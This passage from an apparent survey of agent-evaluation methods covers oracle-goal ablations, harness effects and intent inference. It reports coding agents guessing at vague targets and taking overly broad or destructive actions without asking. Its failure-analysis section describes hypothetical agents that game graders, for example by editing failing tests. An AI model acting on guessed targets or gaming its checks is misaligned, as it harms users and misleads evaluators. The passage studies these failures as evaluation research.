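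Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026), in *Asking What Matters*, removed information more selectively. They sorted each issue's contents into categories, such as error messages, expected behaviour and how to implement the repair. GPT-5 then rewrote the issue without one to three of these categories. An agent built on the open model Seed OSS 36B succeeded 23.7% of the time on 700 shortened issues, compared with 43.8% on the full versions.

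The 20-point gap seems to reflect evidence about the fault more than the goal. The researchers used Shapley values, which divide the credit for a prediction among its inputs, to measure how closely each category of information was linked to success. Error information scored 0.183, implementation details 0.098 and expected behaviour 0.057. Expected behaviour is the closest of these to a goal, since it describes what the user wants the program to do. An error message mostly helps the agent locate the fault. The intervals around these figures overlap, so the order is only suggestive.

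*Asking What Matters* also trained a small model to write the questions, rewarding it for asking about useful facts that a user would probably know. When a simulated user answered the small model's questions, the agent resolved 36.8% of a related set of 500 shortened issues, which was 88% of the rate it reached with the full text. GPT-5's questions gave the same result, but GPT-5 asked an average of 5.1 per issue, compared with 3.0 for the small model.

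Both studies treat the original issue as the complete specification, but it may be incomplete. In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, Aggarwal and Hu (2026) had two models compare the task descriptions in SWE-bench Verified with the tests that grade them. They flagged 23% of the tasks because the tests require details missing from the description. The 30 best submissions to the benchmark resolved an average of 31% of the flagged tasks and 88% of the rest. Many runs in the supposed oracle condition may therefore fail because the agent still lacks part of the ground-truth goal.

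Carefully written prompts can still leave requirements unstated or ambiguous. *TestJack* (2026), an audit of coding benchmarks, found such requirements in 29 of the 113 tasks in DeepSWE, whose developers had written the prompts from scratch and reviewed them.

### The same model in a different harness

In AM-Bench, the same model's gap varied greatly between harnesses. The table gives percentage success rates for two of the models. "Reduced" is the average over the six incomplete versions, and the gap is in percentage points.

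| Harness | DeepSeek V4 Pro, full | Reduced | Gap | GPT-5.6 Sol, full | Reduced | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 68.8 | 19.1 | 49.7 | 82.6 | 20.6 | 62.0 |
| NanoBot | 81.3 | 15.2 | 66.1 | 83.3 | 6.9 | 76.4 |
| NullClaw | 76.4 | 26.2 | 50.2 | 84.7 | 16.2 | 68.5 |
| OpenClaw | 35.4 | 17.6 | 17.8 | 84.7 | 24.3 | 60.4 |

DeepSeek V4 Pro has a gap of 66 points in NanoBot and 18 in OpenClaw. The OpenClaw gap is small mostly because of a floor effect, since the model succeeded on barely a third of the full tasks there. But the share of success it lost also varies, from 50% in OpenClaw to 81% in NanoBot, so using the ratio instead of the difference does not remove the effect of the harness.

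GPT-5.6 Sol is a clearer case because its success rate with complete requests was almost the same in all four harnesses, but with incomplete requests it succeeded more than three times as often in OpenClaw as in NanoBot. Someone who tested only complete requests would wrongly conclude that the choice of harness hardly matters for this model.

No harness was best for every model. Switching from OpenClaw to NullClaw raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's success on incomplete requests by 8.6 points and lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's by 8.1. NanoBot had the lowest average of the four harnesses, yet GLM-5.3 in NanoBot had the highest success rate of all 20 model-harness combinations, at 30.6%.

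The model rankings also changed. Averaged over the harnesses, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna did best with full information but came fourth and fifth on incomplete requests. DeepSeek V4 Pro was last with full information and first when the goal was missing.

The harness probably matters partly because it affects whether the agent asks questions. On incomplete requests, agents asked in 26.6% of runs in NullClaw and in 8.5% to 10.7% in the other three harnesses. DeepSeek V4 Pro asked in 47.3% of its runs in NullClaw and 3.0% in OpenClaw. Its success rates in those two harnesses differ by 9 points as scored, and by 35 points with the estimated benefit of answers included. An oracle gap therefore applies to a particular model in a particular harness, and a report that names only the model is incomplete.

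### Acting on the wrong target

In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at what agents do when they guess. Their benchmark, UnderSpecBench, has 69 families of tasks in software operations, such as deleting old branches of a code repository or restarting a service. Each family has one correct action, which stays fixed while the wording varies in three ways. Intent clarity, which is how explicitly the user states the action, has four levels. Target certainty also has four, ranging from a full name to phrases like "the old one", which could fit several objects. The third variation is whether the operation affects a contained system or a shared one, where a mistake would do more damage. This gives 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 wordings per family, or 2,208 prompts.

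The grader compares the state of the system before and after the run. It records whether the agent acted on the wrong target and whether its action was too broad, for example a more destructive command than it needed. A run is a safe success if the agent takes the correct action and does nothing else. The table shows the percentage of runs with each result, over all wordings.

| Harness and model | Safe success | Wrong target | Too broad | Either error | Asked the user |
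|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.8 | 15.8 | 26.0 | 27.9 | 38.3 |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 25.3 | 20.3 | 31.0 | 32.2 | 10.5 |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek V4 | 36.8 | 31.8 | 44.4 | 46.3 | 1.7 |
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.4 | 13.1 | 24.9 | 27.0 | 44.5 |
| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 15.5 | 24.3 | 31.4 | 32.6 | 31.8 |

The paper's abstract gives a much higher error rate. Of the runs in which the agent acted at all, 55.8% to 67.8% crossed at least one boundary. Only the rates in the table are comparable with success rates over all runs.

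DeepSeek V4 had the most safe successes and also the most errors, because it acted in 83% of its runs and almost never asked. A benchmark that recorded only successes would rank it first. Codex-5.1-mini asked three times as often in its developer's harness as in OpenCode, where it more often stopped after a plan or a dry run. Ji and colleagues suspect the difference depends on whether the harness offers the model an explicit way to ask.

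Uncertainty about the target did the most harm. Among runs in which the agent acted, the share that hit the wrong target rose from 9.6% when the instruction fully named the target to 75.1% when the reference was vaguest. The share that acted too broadly rose from 31.4% to 87.0%. Agents also acted somewhat less often when the target was vague. Including runs in which the agent did not act, safe successes fell from about 48% to about 5%.

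The equivalent gap for intent clarity is about 20 points. Agents could often work out what to do when they knew which object the user meant, so this smaller gap probably reflects more misreading. It doesn't measure misreading alone, because the vaguer wordings also added hints that the agent was working on a live system. The gap for target certainty mostly reflects missing information, since careful reading can't reveal which of several old branches "the old one" is. The sensible response was to ask, and agents did ask more often as the target became less certain.

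The potential for damage made almost no difference to how often agents acted. They acted in 65.5% of runs on contained systems and 64.0% on shared ones. They seem to have responded somewhat to missing facts, but hardly at all to the damage a mistake could do.

### How far the gaps can be compared

In all these studies, success rates fell when the evaluator removed relevant information, but how much they fell varied widely. The table gives approximate success rates over all runs, in per cent.

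| Tasks and what the agent lacked | Full information | Reduced | Gap (points) | Share of success lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office and command-line work, goal missing | 77 | 13 | 64 | 84% |
| Office and command-line work, goal ambiguous | 77 | 25 | 52 | 67% |
| Software operations, target vague | 48 | 5 | 43 | 89% |
| Software issues, one to three kinds of fact removed | 44 | 24 | 20 | 46% |
| Software issues, short summary only (Claude Haiku 3.5) | 33 | 15 | 18 | 54% |

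The agents on the software issues lost a smaller share of their success than those on the office tasks, even though they were older or smaller. This is probably because a coding agent can recover some of the missing facts by running the program and reproducing the error, while an agent told to delete "the old one" has nothing comparable to investigate. The smaller loss therefore doesn't show that agents understand software issues better than office requests.

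The full-information conditions also differ. The 48% for the operations tasks is an average over all levels of intent clarity, so many of those instructions were still vague about the action. The office tasks came with steps and sample outputs, and the summarised software issues are compared with originals that included the developers' discussion. *A Unified Issue Resolution Benchmark for Requirement Clarification, Planning, and Code Generation* (2026) stores each software issue's unstated requirements (4.5 on average) separately from a plan for the repair. An evaluator could make a cleaner comparison by giving an agent the requirements without the plan, which would be much closer to stating only the goal.

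That would still leave missing information and misreading mixed together. To separate them, an evaluator could calculate one gap for the shortened requests whose goal people can recover and another for the rest, since only the first gap would come mostly from misreading.

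## Reading the failures that remain

The hypothetical agent from earlier sections still fails 20 of 100 tasks when the evaluator states the goal. Inability to do the tasks is only one possible explanation. For example, a robot that has been told about the book on the sofa may fail to deliver it for several reasons.

| What went wrong | Example | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| The agent could not plan, perceive or act well enough | It does not recognise the book under a magazine | Help with one stage, for example by giving the location, and see if it succeeds |
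| The harness did not carry out the model's decision | The model closes the gripper, but the command times out | Compare the model's command with what changed in the room |
| The agent overlooked or misunderstood the stated goal | It brings a notebook | Ask it to name its goal before it acts |
| The agent understood the goal and did something else | It holds the book up to the camera that scores the test | Block the shortcut and see if it does the task |

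The robot that brings a notebook has misread intent even though the evaluator stated the goal. Some of the failures that remain after the goal is stated are therefore misreadings, and the oracle gap does not count them. Asking the agent to write down its goal can expose these cases, but it may also make the agent more careful. An evaluator should ask in a separate set of runs and check whether the success rate changes.

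Shortcuts are harder to classify. A shortcut that passes the grader counts as a success, so it raises the oracle success rate and doesn't appear among the remaining failures. If the grader rejects the shortcut, the two success rates can't distinguish it from inability. Suppose a coding agent edits the failing test instead of fixing the bug, and the grader rejects this in 10 runs. The evaluator could make the test file read-only and run those tasks again. If the agent fixes 8 of the bugs, it was probably capable of fixing them before. If it fixes none, it may have taken the shortcut because fixing the bugs was too hard.

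### When the harness gets in the way

Amazon Science's *Bridging intent and execution in agentic systems* (2026), written by the developers of a harness for coding agents, describes an "intent-execution gap". The intent is the model's, not the user's. The gap is the mismatch between what the model meant to do and what the harness did, or between what the harness did and what the model thinks it did.

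Many harnesses let the model edit a file by supplying a piece of old text and its replacement. If the old text appears in three functions, the harness can't determine which one to change. Replacing all three may break two of them, and the failed run then looks like bad programming. The developers solve this by having the harness reject the edit and require more of the surrounding text. After a successful edit, the harness also shows the model which lines changed, because a success message alone would not reveal a change in the wrong place.

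Time limits can have a similar effect. Terminal-Bench 2 has 89 command-line tasks with limits on time and computing resources. According to *Bridging intent and execution in agentic systems*, accuracy is typically 5–10% higher without the limits on memory and the agent's time. On five of the tasks, agents often ran out of time under the normal limits but usually succeeded without them. Some of the delay came from the test setup rather than the agent, because several runs on one machine share its internet connection and slow each other's downloads.

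It isn't always clear whether a failure comes from a weak model or an unsuitable harness. Grok 4.20 made incorrect calls to a tool that combined viewing and editing files, and did better when the developers split it into separate tools with the same functions. A failure with the combined tool therefore doesn't show that the model can't edit files. Evaluators can look for such cases by running a sample of the remaining failures in another harness.

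### Recording the agent's interpretation

Measuring what the agent thinks the user wants can also narrow down the cause of a failure. FISER (Wan et al., 2024) makes this possible because its model predicts which object the person wants before choosing any actions. The table below shows the results of its best version on the revised HandMeThat benchmark, with every object visible. The last column is the success rate divided by the share of correct predictions.

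| Level of ambiguity | Right object (%) | Success (%) | Ratio (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93.4 | 89.0 | 95 |
| 2 | 82.3 | 74.0 | 90 |
| 3 | 76.5 | 52.3 | 68 |
| 4 | 68.1 | 42.7 | 63 |

If the robot never succeeds after a wrong prediction, the ratio is its success rate after a correct one. The robot would then seem to get worse at fetching a correctly identified object when the request is more ambiguous. This is odd because every task in this version of the benchmark is to bring the person something.

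Successes that followed wrong predictions could distort the ratios, but they can't alone explain the decline. Wan and colleagues compare each prediction with the object in an expert's demonstration, and the person may be just as happy with another object. Even if every wrong prediction at Level 1 had led to success, the robot would still have succeeded after (89.0 − 6.6) / 93.4, or 88%, of its correct predictions. At Levels 3 and 4, that rate is at most 68% and 63%, respectively.

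The objects at higher levels may be harder to fetch, perhaps because more of them are in closed containers. The prediction scores may also be too high. If they are averages over all the steps of an expert's demonstration, they include steps after the expert has picked up the object, when the answer is obvious. If a third of the predictions were that easy, accuracy on the others at Level 3 would be about 65%, and the ratio would rise from 68% to 81%. An oracle run, which gives the robot the true object, would help to test these explanations. If the robot still did much worse at Level 3 than at Level 1, the Level 3 tasks would be harder to carry out.

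The second measurement can also show where an improvement came from. Another version of FISER predicts the person's subgoal, such as having all the books in the box, before it predicts the object. At Level 4, this raised success from 42.7% to 51.0%, and Wan and colleagues conclude that the model had learned better expectations about what people want. But this version identified the right object only slightly more often, 71.2% of the time, up from 68.1%. If the ratio of success to correct identification had stayed at 63%, success would have risen by only 2 points. Most of the gain seems to have come from the steps after identification, possibly because this version replaces the long record of the person's actions with the predicted subgoal.

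An agent can make correct predictions without understanding the request. Human participants succeeded on only 30% of the Level 4 tasks, where the available information isn't enough to determine what the simulated person wants. FISER probably did better because it had trained on many episodes from the same benchmark and learned what the simulated people tend to ask for.

### Sorting GPT-4 Turbo's failures

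When Wan and colleagues prompted GPT-4 Turbo to follow the same steps, it also named the object before acting, and it succeeded on 36% of the Level 2 tasks. Of its failures, 36% involved bad planning, 31% an incorrect intention, and 23% redundant behaviour, such as handing over a book that was already in the right box. One run can have several kinds of failure, so better plans would not necessarily have made every run with a planning failure succeed.

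Wan and colleagues count redundant behaviour as a failure to understand the person, but it may sometimes be a failure to track the state of the room. A robot can correctly infer that the person is collecting books and still lose track of one that is already in the box. Stating the goal would then help only if the statement made clear which books were left.

They also removed objects that were irrelevant to the person's true goal. Even then, GPT-4 Turbo succeeded less than 85% of the time. They attribute the remaining failures to planning and action, which fits the model's planning failure rate of about 20% of all runs. But the model still had to choose among the relevant objects, so some of these failures could be misreadings of the goal.

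Success fell steeply as irrelevant objects were put back. The drop may reflect trouble understanding the person, but a model can also lose track of the right object in a long list. An evaluator could separate the two by keeping the full list and naming the right object. If success stays high, the list is not the problem.

### Noticing a problem and responding badly

*STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026) studied agents that had a clear goal and still did badly. The agent manages an importer's stock for 26 weeks and is told to keep the total cost as low as possible, so any poor result is a residual failure. The task is difficult because the agent has to infer six hidden conditions from noisy weekly figures: demand, the supplier's health, freight prices, port congestion, product quality and the state of the Suez Canal.

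Shipping a unit by sea costs about $4 and takes at least three weeks, while shipping it by air costs $15 and takes one week. Each unit of unmet demand costs $20. The agent must explain its reasoning with each weekly order. A separate language model reads the explanation and records which of the six conditions the agent describes as a current problem.

Deb and Krishnan compared the agent's cost with that of two programs. One always orders enough to bring stock, including goods in transit, up to a fixed level, and ignores every warning sign. The other uses the same weekly figures as the agent to calculate the probability of each hidden state. It then simulates about 200 possible futures and picks the cheapest action from a short menu. The skill score is

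skill = (C_base − C_agent) / (C_base − C_ref)

where C_base is the cost of the simple rule and C_ref is the average cost of the program that uses the weekly figures. In one episode, these were $9,101 and $6,932, and Claude Sonnet 5 spent $8,539. Its skill was 562 / 2,169 = 0.26, meaning that it achieved about a quarter of the possible saving.

The hidden events do not depend on the agent's actions, so all the models and both programs faced the same shocks. Each model ran once on each of 50 episodes.

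| Model | Problems detected (%) | Average skill | Stock ran short, problem named (% of weeks) | Stock ran short, problem missed (% of weeks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 88 | 0.62 | 26 | 14 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88 | 0.49 | 34 | 19 |
| Grok 4.5 | 87 | −0.13 | 24 | 12 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84 | −0.23 | 26 | 11 |

The models detected nearly the same share of problems, usually within a week, but their costs differed widely. Grok and DeepSeek did worse on average than the rule that ignores warning signs. In one episode, DeepSeek noticed that the canal had closed. It then locked in its freight rate for four weeks, paid for air freight and ordered 80 units, although weekly demand was about 20 and 117 units were already on the way. The closure lasted two weeks, and the response cost far more than it saved.

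Claude made the opposite mistake in another episode. It noticed severe port congestion but stopped ordering by sea while its shelves were empty, because it counted 104 units delayed by the congestion as enough supply. GPT-5.4 often identified a problem but didn't use the available remedy. In 63% of the episodes with serious quality problems, it never paid for an inspection.

In the last two columns of the table, stock ran short more often when the model had named a problem than when it had missed one. This is because the worst problems are both the easiest to notice and the most likely to cause a shortage, not because noticing a problem causes one. A shortage may also result from an order placed weeks earlier.

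The evidence supports a weaker claim than Deb and Krishnan's conclusion that the models fail mainly in how they act, not in how they read the situation. A model gets credit for naming port congestion even if it badly misjudges how long the congestion will last. Claude may have made this mistake with the 104 units. The detection rate also ignores false alarms, so a model that named all six problems every week would score 100%. Still, Grok and DeepSeek would often have spent less by following a simple rule and ignoring the warnings, so detecting real problems was not enough.

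Earlier experiments support this. Deb and Krishnan cite one by Schmied and colleagues, who had models choose repeatedly between options with unknown payoffs. The models reasoned correctly in 87% of their decisions, but still favoured the option with the best payoff so far over the one their own reasoning supported.

### Does the oracle know too much?

Deb and Krishnan object to benchmarks that compare an agent with a program that has access to hidden information. In RetailBench, a simulated shop, the reference program can read parts of the simulation that the agent can't, so when the agent does worse, part of the shortfall comes from missing information and part from poor use of the information it had. Deb and Krishnan's own reference program avoids most of this problem, but they disclose that it still benefits from exact probabilities for the hidden events, while the agent gets only a description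 in words.

The objection applies differently to an oracle goal ablation, because the agent itself receives the hidden goal. The failures that remain in the oracle condition can't come from not knowing the goal, but they can still mix ignorance of other facts with poor decisions. For example, a robot may know that a person wants a book but not know that the book has slipped behind the sofa.

The objection applies more strongly to the oracle gap, because when the goal isn't recoverable, the gap includes failures caused by missing information as well as by misread intent. Choosing tasks with recoverable goals reduces this problem, and an extra condition can measure what remains.

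In that condition, people receive exactly the information the agent has and write down what they think the user wants. The agent then gets their answer instead of the true goal. Suppose people are right about 90% of the hypothetical agent's 100 tasks. As before, the agent completes 80% of tasks when it has the right goal and 10% when it has the wrong one. Its success rate with the people's answers is

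0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.73

The agent succeeded on 59% of tasks with its own interpretation and on 80% with the true goal. Of the 21-point gap, 14 points come from misreading requests that people could understand, and 7 come from requests that lacked information or that people also misread. The comparison is less fair if the human readers are less competent, and the evaluator should present the readers' answers in the same form as the true goals.

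### Inferring a goal without having to act

Another approach is to test the inference by itself. In *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models*, Gusmão, Oren and colleagues (2026) gave models a list of possible goals and some of the actions someone had taken towards one of them. The models had to score each goal and return the most likely one, or several if they tied. The problems came from four standard planning domains, including stacking blocks and delivering packages, and had about 14 possible goals on average.

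The models were compared with a program that uses landmarks, actions that anyone pursuing a particular goal must take at some point. For each goal, the program calculates the share of landmarks that appear among the observed actions, then picks the goal with the largest share. Because it receives the same actions as the models, it is a fair reference in Deb and Krishnan's sense.

Accuracy is the share of problems where the true goal is among the answers. A model can raise it by returning many goals, so Gusmão and colleagues also report precision, which gives only partial credit for ties. If a model returns four goals and one is right, its precision is a quarter. These results are percentages averaged over all the problems.

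| Recogniser | Accuracy, 10% of actions | Precision, 10% of actions | Accuracy, all actions | Precision, all actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmark program | 44.8 | 39.4 | 98.8 | 89.1 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 67.3 | 27.6 | 96.9 | 94.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.3 | 14.9 | 78.5 | 66.3 |
| GPT-4o | 44.3 | 16.4 | 44.8 | 32.1 |
| Qwen 3.5-9B | 3.0 | 3.0 | 24.5 | 23.9 |

When all the actions were visible, the program almost always found the true goal, so the evidence was usually sufficient. GPT-5.4 was only 78.5% accurate, and its errors were therefore mostly due to poor inference. When only a tenth of the actions were visible, even the program missed more than half of the goals, so a model's error is much weaker evidence about its ability. GPT-OSS-20B's apparent advantage over the program on this sparse evidence came with lower precision and an average of 4.9 goals returned, compared with the program's 1.3.

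GPT-4o's accuracy hardly changed between the two conditions, which suggests that it relied on general expectations and made little use of the extra evidence. However, the prompt asked for the scores before the explanation, which may have lowered the accuracy of models that reason best in writing. GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model, beat the much stronger GPT-5.4, but it also generated 5 to 10 times as much text per problem, so the difference may reflect how long each model reasoned more than how well it can recognise goals.

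Testing inference separately from action doesn't remove every execution problem. Qwen often returned an empty or badly formatted answer. In the simplest domain, with only two possible goals, it scored 0% with 30% of the actions visible and 100% with 70%. An evaluator who looked only at the scores would blame Qwen's understanding, when it often failed to give a usable answer.

These tests are also easier than an agent's job in one respect, because the model chooses from a list that contains the true goal, while a robot given a vague request has to think of the possible goals itself. A model's explanation is also an unreliable guide to its choice. GPT-4o sometimes cited the evidence for the right goal and then gave that goal a low score. An agent may likewise write down the right goal and pursue another, so evaluators should compare the written goal with what the agent does.

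### What to train

If the agent usually succeeds when the goal is stated but succeeds much less often when it isn't, it can do the tasks but often doesn't know which one the user wants. If people can infer the goals from the same information, training should concentrate on that inference. Developers can label ambiguous requests with the true goal and reward the agent for naming it correctly, whether or not it then completes the task. If people can't infer the goals either, the agent needs to learn when to ask.

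Wan and colleagues found some support for training the two skills separately. In one version of FISER, they trained one module to identify the object and another to choose actions, giving the second module the true object as input during training. In the other version, they trained a single network to do both. Separate training raised success from 74.3% to 89.0% at Level 1 and from 47.3% to 52.3% at Level 3, but made almost no difference at Levels 2 and 4. These networks had only about 5 million parameters, so the result may not hold for large language models.

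Prompting GPT-4 Turbo to name the object before acting also raised its success rate from 25% to 36% at Level 2 and from 9% to 17% at Level 4. Success fell slightly at Level 1, where there was nothing to infer.

If stating the goal barely changes the agent's success rate, and that rate is low, better inference of intent would add few successes for now. The evaluator should check the harness and the grader before anyone trains the model, because training can't repair a tool that edits the wrong line. If both work, the agent needs practice in planning, perception or tool use, with clearly stated goals so that it isn't penalised for misreading a request when it acted competently. If the agent knows the goal but takes shortcuts, more practice with the same grader may only make it better at them, and the developers need to change what they reward.

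The gap between success with the oracle goal and success with the inferred goal can also be small when an agent often misreads intent, if it fails at execution even with the correct goal. Testing the agent's inference separately, for example by checking predictions like FISER's, can reveal the misreading before execution improves enough to widen the gap.

**A large gap and many residual failures.** Understanding and execution multiply, so progress on either makes progress on the other more valuable. Suppose an agent understands 60% of requests, completes half of those and fails all the requests it misunderstands. Its success rate is 30%. Understanding 70% of requests would raise the rate to 35%, completing 60% of the requests it understood would raise it to 36%, and doing both would raise it to 42%. Each percentage point gained in the weaker skill adds slightly more, but the easier improvement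 may still be the better place to start. The developers should then run both conditions again, because the gap will change even if only execution has improved.
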